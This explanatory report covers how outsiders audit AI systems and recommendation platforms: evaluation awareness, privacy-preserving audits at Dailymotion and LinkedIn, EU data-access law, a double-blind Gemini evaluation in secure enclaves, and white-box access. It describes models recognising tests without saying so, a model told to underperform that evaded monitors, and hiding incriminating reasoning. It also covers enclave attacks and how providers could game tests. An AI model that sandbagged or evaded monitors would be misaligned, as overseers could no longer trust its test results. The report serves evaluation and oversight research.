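An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen by four-fifths, even though the ability to recognise a test had more than tripled. Neither row shows how often the models recognised the test while working on it, because the question may have prompted the recognition and a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

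Auditors with white-box access can look in the activations for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, internal signals suggested that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Of individual conversation turns, 6.5% showed clear awareness only in the activations, and about 1% showed it in the text. Anthropic's more recent system card for Mythos 5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

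It is unclear how reliable such internal signals are. To check, Donnelly and colleagues built a model that adds the symbol § to its answer when it recognises a test but rarely mentions the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using ten probes, 22 measures from a tool that translates activations into words, and activation oracles. None predicted it reliably. The researchers consider this an easy case, because their model relied on obvious clues such as the format of an exam question. A low reading from similar tools is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

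Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness and repeated some of its tests. The company reports, in a passage quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist with misuse, with limited effects elsewhere. It offers two explanations: the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would be equally suspicious of a real request. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that awareness had "only modest behavioral effects". Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about a test had at most a small effect on the answers.

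OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one limit on what its alignment tests show. It also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without getting caught, its monitors did not detect the underperformance. These were deliberately adversarial tests, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall. The company nevertheless concludes that auditors need methods that do not depend on a model's written reasoning.

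An auditor limited to an API can make test prompts look more like ordinary work, for example by basing them on real users' requests, but it is hard to check whether the model still recognises them as tests. Asking the model during the conversation changes the test, and its answer in a new conversation may not reflect what it recognised in the first one. An auditor with white-box access can also try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, but thezvi notes that this reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced the unspoken awareness.

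## Running outside researchers' code on platform data

An auditor can study what a system did when nobody was testing it, instead of making tests harder to recognise. Social networks and video platforms keep logs of what their recommendation algorithms showed to real users. Companies rarely share these logs, which reveal people's viewing habits. In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers analyse such a log without reading it. They sent the company their code and received only the results.

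The pilot was part of the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. The Christchurch Call is a coalition of governments, technology companies and civil-society groups, formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. A New Zealand government report found that online content had helped radicalise him, and the coalition wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms lead people to such material. According to the launch statement, published in AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022), the first project would take about nine months and cost about US$1.5 million. New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft backed it, and OpenMined built the software, PySyft.

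### From mock data to a result

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains the simplest version of the procedure, using a log of replies from the language model GPT-2:

1. The company sets up a server and loads the real log. It also loads *mock data*, a table with the same columns and types of data but invented values.
2. The researcher downloads the mock data and uses it to write a program, for example one that measures how toxic the model's replies are.
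3. The researcher submits the program, which asks for permission to use one particular dataset.
4. The company reads the code, tries it on the mock data and discusses any changes with the researcher.
5. If the company approves the program, it runs it on the real log and releases the result.

An ordinary API supports only the queries its designers anticipated, whereas a researcher here can propose any analysis that can be written as a program. The researcher also doesn't have to travel, unlike those who use the US government's secure research data centres. There, approved researchers enter without their electronic devices, write their analysis on site and leave without the results, which staff review first.

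In OpenMined's tutorial, the company runs the approved program itself, looks at the result and then deposits it for the researcher to collect. A dishonest company could change the result before depositing it. It could also load a doctored log at the start, and OpenMined says that in this version the auditor has to trust the company not to do that. In structured transparency terms, the arrangement provides input privacy but neither input verification nor output verification. OpenMined planned to add verification in more elaborate versions.

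### Did Dailymotion amplify suggestive videos?

The researchers proposed to study how a video's "suggestiveness score" related to how much Dailymotion's algorithms amplified it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025), in *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, report that the log held 10 million recommendation records from three algorithms. The score was Dailymotion's own measure, which combined signals of violence and sexual content. Algorithm A, which handled 77% of the traffic, recommended videos with scores across the whole range, while algorithms B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues suggest that Dailymotion separated the content deliberately, to protect advertisers' brands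 or comply with regulations. The log isn't enough to confirm this, since B and C might have served parts of the site where all the videos scored below 0.5.

A claim about amplification also depends on the comparison. One possible measure is

amplification = share of recommendations / share in the comparison set.

Suppose highly suggestive videos receive 5% of recommendations. If they also make up 5% of the catalogue, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm appears neutral. If the baseline is instead what people watch through their own searches, and these videos make up only 2% of that, the ratio is 2.5. Neither paper gives the baseline behind the finding, so it is hard to say how strong the finding is.

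The researchers also had to take Dailymotion's scores as given. If its software gave low scores to some kind of violent video, the analysis would miss any amplification of those videos. The score also combined violent and sexual content, so an algorithm could promote violent videos and demote sexual ones without changing the overall pattern. Dailymotion states in an undated policy that it does not recommend videos to which it has restricted access because of sensitive content. If it already excluded them in 2023, the finding does not cover the most extreme videos on the site.

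Beers and Toner mention that the software also could not yet prevent cheating by deleting part of the log or replacing the audited model with another one. Even a complete log would not have shown whether anyone became more extreme after watching the videos, which was the coalition's original concern. Finding that out would take information about people's lives outside the platform.

The researchers also measured how unequally the algorithms distributed recommendations, using the Gini coefficient. For *n* videos, where video *i* receives *xᵢ* recommendations and the average is *x̄*,

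*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ | *xᵢ* − *xⱼ* | / (2*n*²*x̄*).

The coefficient is 0 if every video receives the same number and close to 1 if a single video out of many receives them all. Four videos with 1, 1, 1 and 7 recommendations give 0.45. The pilot at LinkedIn, the professional social network, produced figures for comparison:

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
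| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |

Dailymotion's main algorithm clearly concentrated attention on a few videos. The comparison between companies is less informative, because LinkedIn's data covered only the post at the top of a user's feed in each session. LinkedIn feeds also depend heavily on who each user knows, which would spread attention across more posts under almost any algorithm.

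### The pilots at LinkedIn and Twitter

LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows. The researchers asked which industries were visible on the platform, and whether the choice of algorithm affected how job advertisements reached people in different industries. Wagh and colleagues report that technology, finance and law were over-represented two to three times relative to their share of US employment. They present this as evidence that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias. But lawyers and programmers probably use LinkedIn more than manual workers do, so the same pattern would appear even if the algorithm treated every post alike.

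Twitter was supposed to provide the first test. It said in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* that it wanted outsiders to be able to replicate its study of how its algorithms amplified political content, first with synthetic data and later with the real data. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter and disbanded the team responsible, according to *Musk's Twitter Shake-Up Could Deliver a Critical Blow to Social Media Research*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Beers and Toner still mention a collaboration with Twitter, but *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, lists only Dailymotion and LinkedIn as platforms where the software was in use when the first phase ended in November 2023.

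OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* summarises the initiative's technical report by Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia. All four also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Wagh and colleagues, which lists OpenMined as their affiliation. Most of the evidence about how well the software worked therefore comes from people connected with OpenMined, which made it.

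The pilot shows that companies will let outsiders ask questions about their production data when the outsiders can't take the data away. Beers and Toner add that the arrangement avoided a lengthy legal review. The pilot remained small, involving four researchers and two companies. RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported a pledge of US$1.3 million in new funding and technical support to expand the initiative. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still described a global research network as a goal for future phases.

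### How two averages can reveal one person's record

Approving each program separately does not ensure output privacy, because researchers can subtract averages just as they can subtract counts. Suppose one program computes the average time that 200 viewers in a small town spent watching suggestive videos last month, and the result is 31 minutes. A second program computes the average for the town's viewers who joined before 3 May, and the result is 30 minutes. A reviewer would probably approve both programs, because each returns one average over a large group.

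If only one of the 200 viewers joined after that date, the researcher can subtract the totals:

200 × 31 − 199 × 30 = 6,200 − 5,970 = 230 minutes.

The researcher now knows how long that person watched suggestive videos, and may know who it is. To prevent this by hand, a reviewer would have to compare each program with every earlier one, including other researchers' programs, because researchers might share their results. Requiring a minimum group size doesn't help, because both groups are large.

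The random noise of differential privacy prevents this. To set the amount, the company first decides how much one person can affect the result. If it counts at most 300 minutes per viewer, one person can change an average over 200 people by at most 300/200 = 1.5 minutes. The company then draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and has a sharp peak there. The average size of the noise is

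maximum effect of one person / *ε* = 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 minutes, for *ε* = 0.5.

The researcher might now see 33 minutes instead of 31, which is still useful as a rough description of the town. But subtracting one total from another no longer reveals the last viewer's minutes, because multiplying by 200 turns a 3-minute error into a 600-minute one. With noise in both totals, the estimate for that viewer would be off by 900 minutes on average, when the true value must be between 0 and 300.

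But a patient researcher could submit both programs many times and average the answers. After 10,000 runs of each, most of the noise would have cancelled out, and the estimate for the last viewer would be off by only about 10 minutes. The company therefore sets a *privacy budget*, a limit on the total *ε* of all the answers:

*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₖ ≤ *ε*total.

With a budget of 1, the researcher could ask two questions at *ε* = 0.5 or ten at *ε* = 0.1. At *ε* = 0.1, the noise would average 15 minutes, about half the figure the researcher wants. With millions of viewers, the noise would be negligible.

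LinkedIn used this method. According to OpenDP, a project that develops open-source software for differential privacy, LinkedIn required the researchers to write differentially private queries, and its data managers set a budget for each one. OpenDP does not say how large the budgets were or whether they protected a whole person or a single row. The difference matters because each row described one session. At *ε* = 0.1, one row can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^0.1, or about 1.1. If the guarantee covers only single rows, it is much weaker for a person with 50 sessions, whose data can change the probability by a factor of up to *e*^5, or about 148.

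Accounts of Dailymotion's protections conflict. The case study *OpenMined* says that queries at both companies ran under a privacy budget. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion chose to approve each query by hand instead of requiring differential privacy, although they also call their Gini coefficient for Dailymotion differentially private. If Dailymotion did rely on manual approval, its reviewers would have had to notice combinations like the two averages on their own.

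Mistakes also use up part of the budget. The LinkedIn researchers could not have written working queries without mock data, but the mock data misled them. It was smaller than the real dataset and followed a bell curve, while the real data had many extreme values, which they had to learn from repeated requests. In the viewing example, a researcher whose mock data contained nobody above 300 minutes would choose 300 as the limit. If some real viewers watched for 3,000 minutes, the reported average would be too low. Raising the limit to 3,000 would fix this but make the noise ten times as large, and the researcher would have only the budget left over from the first attempt.

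### Facebook's partnerships with academics

Researchers who receive data directly can also get wrong results without knowing it. Social Science One, a partnership that began in 2018, was meant to give academics data on how Facebook affected elections and democracy. Its main dataset, about the web links people saw and shared on Facebook, did not arrive until February 2020, after the project's funders had threatened to withdraw. Facebook had spent much of the time working on privacy, and it added differentially private noise to the figures.

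In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the data did not match a report Facebook had published about its most widely viewed content. Facebook then told researchers that the dataset had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not estimate. It apologised and blamed a technical error. Researchers can allow for privacy noise because they know its likely size, but they could not have allowed for missing users they didn't know about. Giglietto found the error only because Facebook had published something to compare the data with. Researchers who send code to a company's server need such comparisons even more, since they can't look through the rows for anything odd.

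For the 2020 US election, Facebook's parent company Meta let a group of academics work with its own researchers on data from consenting users. Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 7/31* describes the first four studies, published in 2023, as "complicated and disputed". The studies indicated that limiting algorithmic recommendations did not significantly change people's partisanship or political knowledge. In one experiment, some participants saw posts in chronological order for three months, while a control group kept Facebook's usual algorithm.

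In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that the usual algorithm had changed during the experiment. Facebook had introduced emergency measures after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and these reduced the misinformation that the control group saw. For example, if untrustworthy sources normally made up 5% of the algorithmic feed, but 3% under the emergency measures and 4% of the chronological feed, the experiment would make the algorithm appear to reduce misinformation when it usually increases it.

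Facebook had publicly acknowledged temporary measures in November 2020. The letter's main complaint is that readers could mistake a result about an unusual few months for a result about Facebook's algorithm in general. It doesn't show that the experiment measured anything incorrectly. To prevent that misreading, outside researchers need a dated record of every change to the system they are studying, as well as the data.

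### Compulsory access in the European Union

All of these projects depended on the company's consent. Dailymotion could reject any question, and Beers and Toner argue that the law should make companies cooperate with important research they would rather decline. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires this of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's first list of such services, published in April 2023, included LinkedIn, Facebook and Twitter but not Dailymotion.

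Article 40 creates two routes for researchers. Under the first, "vetted researchers" can get data the platform keeps private. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show they can keep the data secure and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data to study *systemic risks* in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, or to assess what the platform does about those risks.

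The researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do if it doesn't have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. A regulator therefore decides which questions are legitimate, whereas Dailymotion had made that decision itself.

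Detailed rules for this route took effect on 29 October 2025. They let the regulator choose the form of access, which can be a transfer of files or a secure environment where researchers work on data they can't take away. Software like PySyft could supply such an environment. The researchers would still need a way to check whether the data was complete. Article 40 helps indirectly, because it also lets regulators demand data to check a company's compliance and require an explanation of how its recommendation algorithm works.

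The second route covers data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and the number of people who reacted to them. Researchers from non-profit organisations can use it too, without going through a national regulator. The Commission's early enforcement concerned this route. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter), for obstructing researchers' access to public data, using misleading blue checkmarks and having an inadequate advertising database.

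## Testing a Gemini model with secret prompts and secret weights

Dailymotion's staff read the outside researchers' code before running it. If that code had contained safety test questions, the company could have trained its model to answer them. On 27 August 2026, Google announced a test whose questions it could not read. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google did not see the evaluators' prompts and that the evaluators did not see the weights of Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

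Two organisations tested the model separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank in the United States, took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. AVERI's co-founder Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute wants to make outside audits of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software used in the Dailymotion pilot, and Google supplied the model and the cloud computers that ran the tests.

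### Why the evaluator needs privacy

Most work on outside access to AI systems deals with protecting the provider's secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the evaluator's secrets matter just as much and that existing arrangements protect them badly. If a company can watch an evaluator at work, others have less reason to trust the evaluator's independence or its results.

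Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10% of the prompts in a benchmark. The company then trains it, perhaps by accident, to refuse half of the prompts that drew harmful replies. The measured rate falls to 5%, but the model is as harmful as before on prompts outside the benchmark.

After a leak, the evaluator also cannot reuse its prompts. MLCommons keeps a reserve of unused prompts to replace old ones, and every prompt sent through a provider's API may have to come out of that reserve.

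Companies already sign contracts to keep test prompts confidential and promise not to log them. Isaac and colleagues write that such safeguards "have long kept external test prompts confidential". In the joint technical report on the pilot, however, Trask and colleagues warn that prompts could still end up in training data despite a contract and a no-logging system. Both may be right, since a company that kept its promise would have trouble proving it.

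If the prompts are secret, Google can't check whether they were reasonable or whether the evaluator graded the replies correctly, and it can't easily fix a failure it can't see. The evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing a commitment to its prompts before the test and revealing a few of them, chosen at random, if Google disputes the result, though it would then have to retire the prompts it revealed.

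### A rehearsal with nothing to hide

In 2024 OpenMined had rehearsed the method with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the rehearsal used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

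Each organisation set up a server with its real asset, either the model or the questions, and a mock version of it. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The two servers then sent the encrypted model and questions to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which had an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running large AI models. The enclave returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

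The participants, all on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the computation and get a result. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that, and the other 96% was human work. The 28 minutes do not appear to include setting up the servers, opening the firewalls or getting each organisation's permission to take part. The participants also found that the process exposed them to too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

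The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, meaning how its layers fit together. This didn't matter for a public model, but a company would normally keep its latest model's architecture secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the rehearsal did not achieve the central goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

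Another prototype, *Attestable Audits* (2025), ran safety benchmarks in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Its designers called this a conservative choice, since they expected Intel's and AMD's versions to be faster and to need less trusted software. They noted that these versions could also be combined with an H100 GPU (the chip that does most of a language model's calculations) to run larger models. At that time, however, an enclave could not span several GPUs, which limited the size of model that anyone could test this way.

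### From submission to result

An enclave normally protects one customer from the company that owns the computer. A double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The provider gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and any code for analysing the replies.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
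3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the prompts. For plain text in and text out, they can simply name a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its assets and code through an encrypted connection. It may black out parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
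7. The enclave runs the code once it has both approvals, and sends the result to whichever party they chose beforehand.

The third step matters most, because after it the parties send their secrets to a machine they can't inspect. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing control to it, so the attestation covers every layer.

A hash alone shows that the enclave runs some fixed piece of software, but not what the software does. The procedure therefore calls for *reproducible builds*, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and so the same hash. The evaluator can compile the code itself or ask someone it trusts to do it. If the operator had substituted a different program, one honest person would expose the switch by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

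Two further checks prevent misuse of a genuine attestation. The evaluator sends a new random number with its request, and the enclave must include that number in the attestation, so nobody can present an old attestation from a machine that has since changed. The attestation also contains an encryption key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator uses that key to ensure that its prompts go to the attested enclave and not to another computer that passes along the enclave's attestation.

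### Approving code that one cannot read

Trask and colleagues explain the sixth step with a classic puzzle. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could agree on a short program that compares two numbers and then deletes them. Each millionaire reads the program, checks that the enclave is running it, and types in their balance.

This works because the program itself contains no secrets. But the code that runs a commercial language model contains secrets, and an evaluator may also want to hide how it analyses the replies. If neither side can read the other's code, the evaluator can't rule out that the provider's code copies the prompts and sends them elsewhere.

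The proposed solution relies on secret code being built from ordinary operations. A language model mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, and public libraries such as PyTorch contain these operations. The trade secret is which operations the developer combines and how. The provider can therefore black out the sensitive lines, and a program called syft-restrict checks that they use only operations from an agreed list. None of these operations can send data over a network or write it anywhere it could leak from. The evaluator therefore knows that the hidden lines can't send its prompts anywhere, even though it doesn't know what they compute.

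The secret prompts can still affect the model's replies, and hidden code could in principle disguise the prompts as part of the output. If only the evaluator can decrypt the output, this wouldn't reveal the prompts to anyone else, because the evaluator wrote them. A list of permitted operations also can't show that the hidden code runs the model faithfully.

The pilot did not achieve this part of the design. Checking all the code against such a list would have required Google to rebuild Flash-Lite from components in public libraries, and the team decided that this was too much engineering for the project. Some of Google's own code stayed in the enclave, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither read this code nor confirm which operations it used.

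Google's code communicated with the other software through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. This sensible precaution shows how the code was meant to communicate, but doesn't prove that it couldn't communicate in other ways. For this part of the software, AVERI had to rely on the enclave's general restrictions and Google's good faith.

### What each side saw

AVERI's prompts came from the part of AILuminate that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The people who wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements, and even most members of the MLCommons working groups had not seen the prompts.

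In the general design, the evaluator receives only summary figures, but in the pilot AVERI received the encrypted replies, decrypted them and had its own staff grade them. Sharing the replies revealed little of Google's confidential information, since anyone can buy replies from Flash-Lite through the ordinary API.

| | AVERI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden | Visible |
| Prompts | Visible | Hidden |
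| Model's replies | Visible | Hidden |
| Code that ran the model | Partly visible | Visible |
| Model's architecture | Unclear, since some of the code stayed hidden | Visible |
| Results | Visible | A confidential report from AVERI |

Because Google operated the cloud, it could presumably also see when the machine was running and how much encrypted data went in and out. It might have used this to estimate the number of prompts, but not their content.

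AVERI gave Google some qualitative findings and small-scale quantitative ones, but nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest that summarises AVERI's own account. The technical report also omits the number of prompts, the running time and the price.

The number of prompts would matter a good deal to anyone who wanted to interpret a score. If a model gives no harmful reply to *n* randomly chosen prompts, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of harmful replies is about

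3 / *n*.

With 100 prompts, the true rate of harmful replies could still be 3%, and with 1,000 it could be 0.3%. Either rate would mean many harmful replies from a model that answers millions of requests. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but outsiders can learn nothing from it about how safe Flash-Lite is.

Keeping the results confidential also allows a form of cheating that Trask and colleagues describe. A developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and then published the best result. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The best of the 27 will look about 4 points better than it is. A provider could do the same in an enclave without seeing the prompts. To prevent this,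 the parties would have to agree before the test how many versions to run and which results to publish.

Nearly all the information about the pilot comes from its participants. Fifteen of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. Google was an early funder of OpenMined. Brundage wrote that AVERI took no payment for its work, and AVERI's policy is to refuse money from the leading AI companies, although it accepts API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind. No outsider has checked the participants' account, though none of this suggests that it is wrong, and they were frank about several weaknesses. If independent testers tried and failed to extract prompts from a similar enclave, that would be stronger evidence that the pilot's prompts were safe.

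### Size and cost

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of the enclave below 5%, a figure they took from NVIDIA, which makes the H100, and did not measure in the pilot. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a similar figure for its newer Blackwell chips, which reach "up to 98%" of their normal speed in protected mode. That is the best case, and a program that sends the GPU many small tasks loses more speed because encryption slows down each transfer of data to the GPU and each new piece of work.

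Even a much larger slowdown would matter little for a test that runs once. As in the rehearsal, the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. That could become a serious obstacle if such audits become routine. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will require developers of advanced AI with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits.

Model size is a harder limit. The pilot used one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Flash-Lite is a small model. Google described it as the fastest and cheapest of its Gemini 2.5 family when it became generally available in July 2025. The participants call it "frontier-class" in August 2026, which is generous. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes and need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold the weights.

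Hardware has improved since *Attestable Audits* reported that enclaves could not span several GPUs. NVIDIA now supports up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one protected group and encrypts the traffic between them. Trask and colleagues want to extend the method to clusters of machines. According to the report on the 2024 rehearsal, this brings a new risk, because someone who watches the timing of messages between GPUs might learn about a model's structure without decrypting anything.

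### Relying on Google to keep secrets from Google

An enclave protects secrets only as long as the cloud operator and the chip manufacturers do not collude. The manufacturers in the pilot were Intel, which made the processor's protection, and NVIDIA. Trask and colleagues argue that the closed software inside an Intel processor is tolerable because every customer gets the same version, which makes it hard to target any one customer. The attestation also includes the software's version number, so an evaluator can refuse a processor with outdated software.

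The bigger problem is that the cloud operator was Google, the company from which AVERI wanted to hide the prompts. Google also wrote the enclave code that AVERI couldn't inspect, supplied the enclave's operating system, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. The operating system's source code is public, and outsiders have validated its build process, but each build includes a private signing key, so nobody outside Google can reproduce a build and compare the hash.

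A cloud operator would normally need a manufacturer's help to cheat. In the pilot, Google might have been able to cheat alone if its verification service had approved an enclave that was running something else, or if the uninspected code had contained a hidden way to leak data. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the attestation arrangement increases the trust placed in Google. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect because neither the owner of the model nor the owner of the questions controlled the machine. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestations.

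Google risked much less than AVERI did. Google kept its weights on its own computers, where they would have been anyway, while AVERI sent its prompts to computers owned by the company being tested. A future pilot could distribute the risk more evenly by using a cloud that neither side owns, but the model provider would then have to send its weights to another company, possibly a competitor.

AVERI's prompts were still far better protected than they would have been with an ordinary API, where one carelessly kept log could be enough to leak them. Breaking into an enclave takes deliberate effort, so the pilot protects well against careless contamination, which may well be the more common kind, but less well against a company that has decided to cheat.

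### Attacks on enclaves

A determined attacker could also attack the hardware. *Attestable Audits* and the report on the 2024 rehearsal both cite several types of published attacks on enclaves. In a *side-channel* attack, the attacker infers secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of the memory it uses. In *fault injection*, the attacker disturbs the chip so that it makes a mistake that reveals information. In *memory aliasing*, the attacker makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory, so that a program outside the enclave may be able to reach the enclave's data.

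Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine, which a neutral operator can restrict by keeping its buildings locked. Locks offer less protection when the operator has an interest in the secrets, because its own staff can reach the machine.

The worst case is a leak of the secret from which a processor derives its signing key. An attacker with that secret could set up an ordinary computer, sign a false attestation that it is an enclave, and wait for the evaluator to connect. The evaluator's own checks would not detect the fraud, because the hashes would match and the signature would be valid. The evaluator would then send its prompts to a machine that the attacker can read.

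Manufacturers fix flaws as researchers find them. In *Attestable Audits*, the attested hashes cover the enclave's firmware and software, so verifiers can stop accepting any version with a known weakness. If a flaw casts doubt on a result, the evaluator can repeat the test on a repaired machine, but the repair can't undo a leak of prompts or weights. An evaluator should therefore expect any enclave to have undiscovered flaws and avoid putting its entire reserve of prompts into one. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this dependence on hardware but have other difficulties.

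Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help with tests of dangerous capabilities such as hacking. They suggest that if a model tried to change its weights or break out of its test environment, the hash would no longer match the attestation and the enclave would stop at once. The method they describe would not be enough for this, because the enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads. NVIDIA likewise describes attestation as typically a single check at the start. A change that a model made later would go unnoticed unless another mechanism kept checking.

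### Is it the model that customers use?

The attestation doesn't show that Google loaded the same weights it uses in its public service. A provider could load a safer version for the evaluator, just as the lender could train a second model for its auditor, and the procedure would still run without an error. Trask and colleagues describe no check against this.

The obvious remedy is for the enclave to compute a hash of the weights and give it to the evaluator, which would tie the result to one version of the model. If Google also served its customers from enclaves, those enclaves could attest to the same hash. But Google would then have to run a large commercial service in protected mode, a much bigger undertaking than one test.

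An evaluator could get weaker evidence by comparing replies. The tests of model substitution had no independent source of reference replies for closed models, but an enclave could supply them. The evaluator would add some harmless, ordinary-looking prompts to its secret ones, run them all in the enclave, and later send only the harmless ones to the public API. If the API's replies differ from the enclave's by more than chance would explain, the tested model may not be the one on sale. Google would not know which prompts the evaluator had used, so it would have trouble recognising them among its customers' requests and answering them with the safer model.

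This comparison would have the same weaknesses as those tests, including false alarms caused by hardware differences. A public service may also add filters and a system prompt to the model. The technical report doesn't mention whether the enclave contained any of these. If it held only the model, AVERI's results could differ from what users experience, even with identical weights. The evaluator and the provider would need to agree before the test whether they are examining the model or the whole product.

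## Inspecting a model's internals without receiving its weights

In the Gemini pilot, AVERI could study only the model's replies. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that works on AI policy, has proposed a way for auditors to also study a model's internal calculations while the weights stay in a secure enclave. In 2026 it tried the method on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters.

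Evaluators want this access partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, including steering, to deal with models that recognise a test without mentioning it. White-box tools have a mixed record so far, but auditors can't try better ones without access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations. The earlier *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) looked for secure ways to go beyond black-box access. Alejandro Tlaie later worked on Pour Demain's enclave tests.

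### Four kinds of signal

The provider and the auditor each put the same things into the enclave as in the Gemini pilot. The new part is an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", described in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an ICML 2026 conference paper on the design. The auditor's code can use the interface to request certain signals from the running model, but not the weights themselves. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, there are four kinds:

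- *Activation capture* copies the activations from a chosen layer of the model, for example to train a probe that detects whether the model suspects a test.
- *Steering* changes the activations. An auditor could use it to suppress the model's suspicion, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.
- *Expert routing* applies to models that contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. An auditor could check whether questions about weapons go to experts that the model otherwise rarely uses.
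- *Input gradients* show how sensitive the result is to each part of the input, so an auditor could use them to find out which words triggered a refusal.

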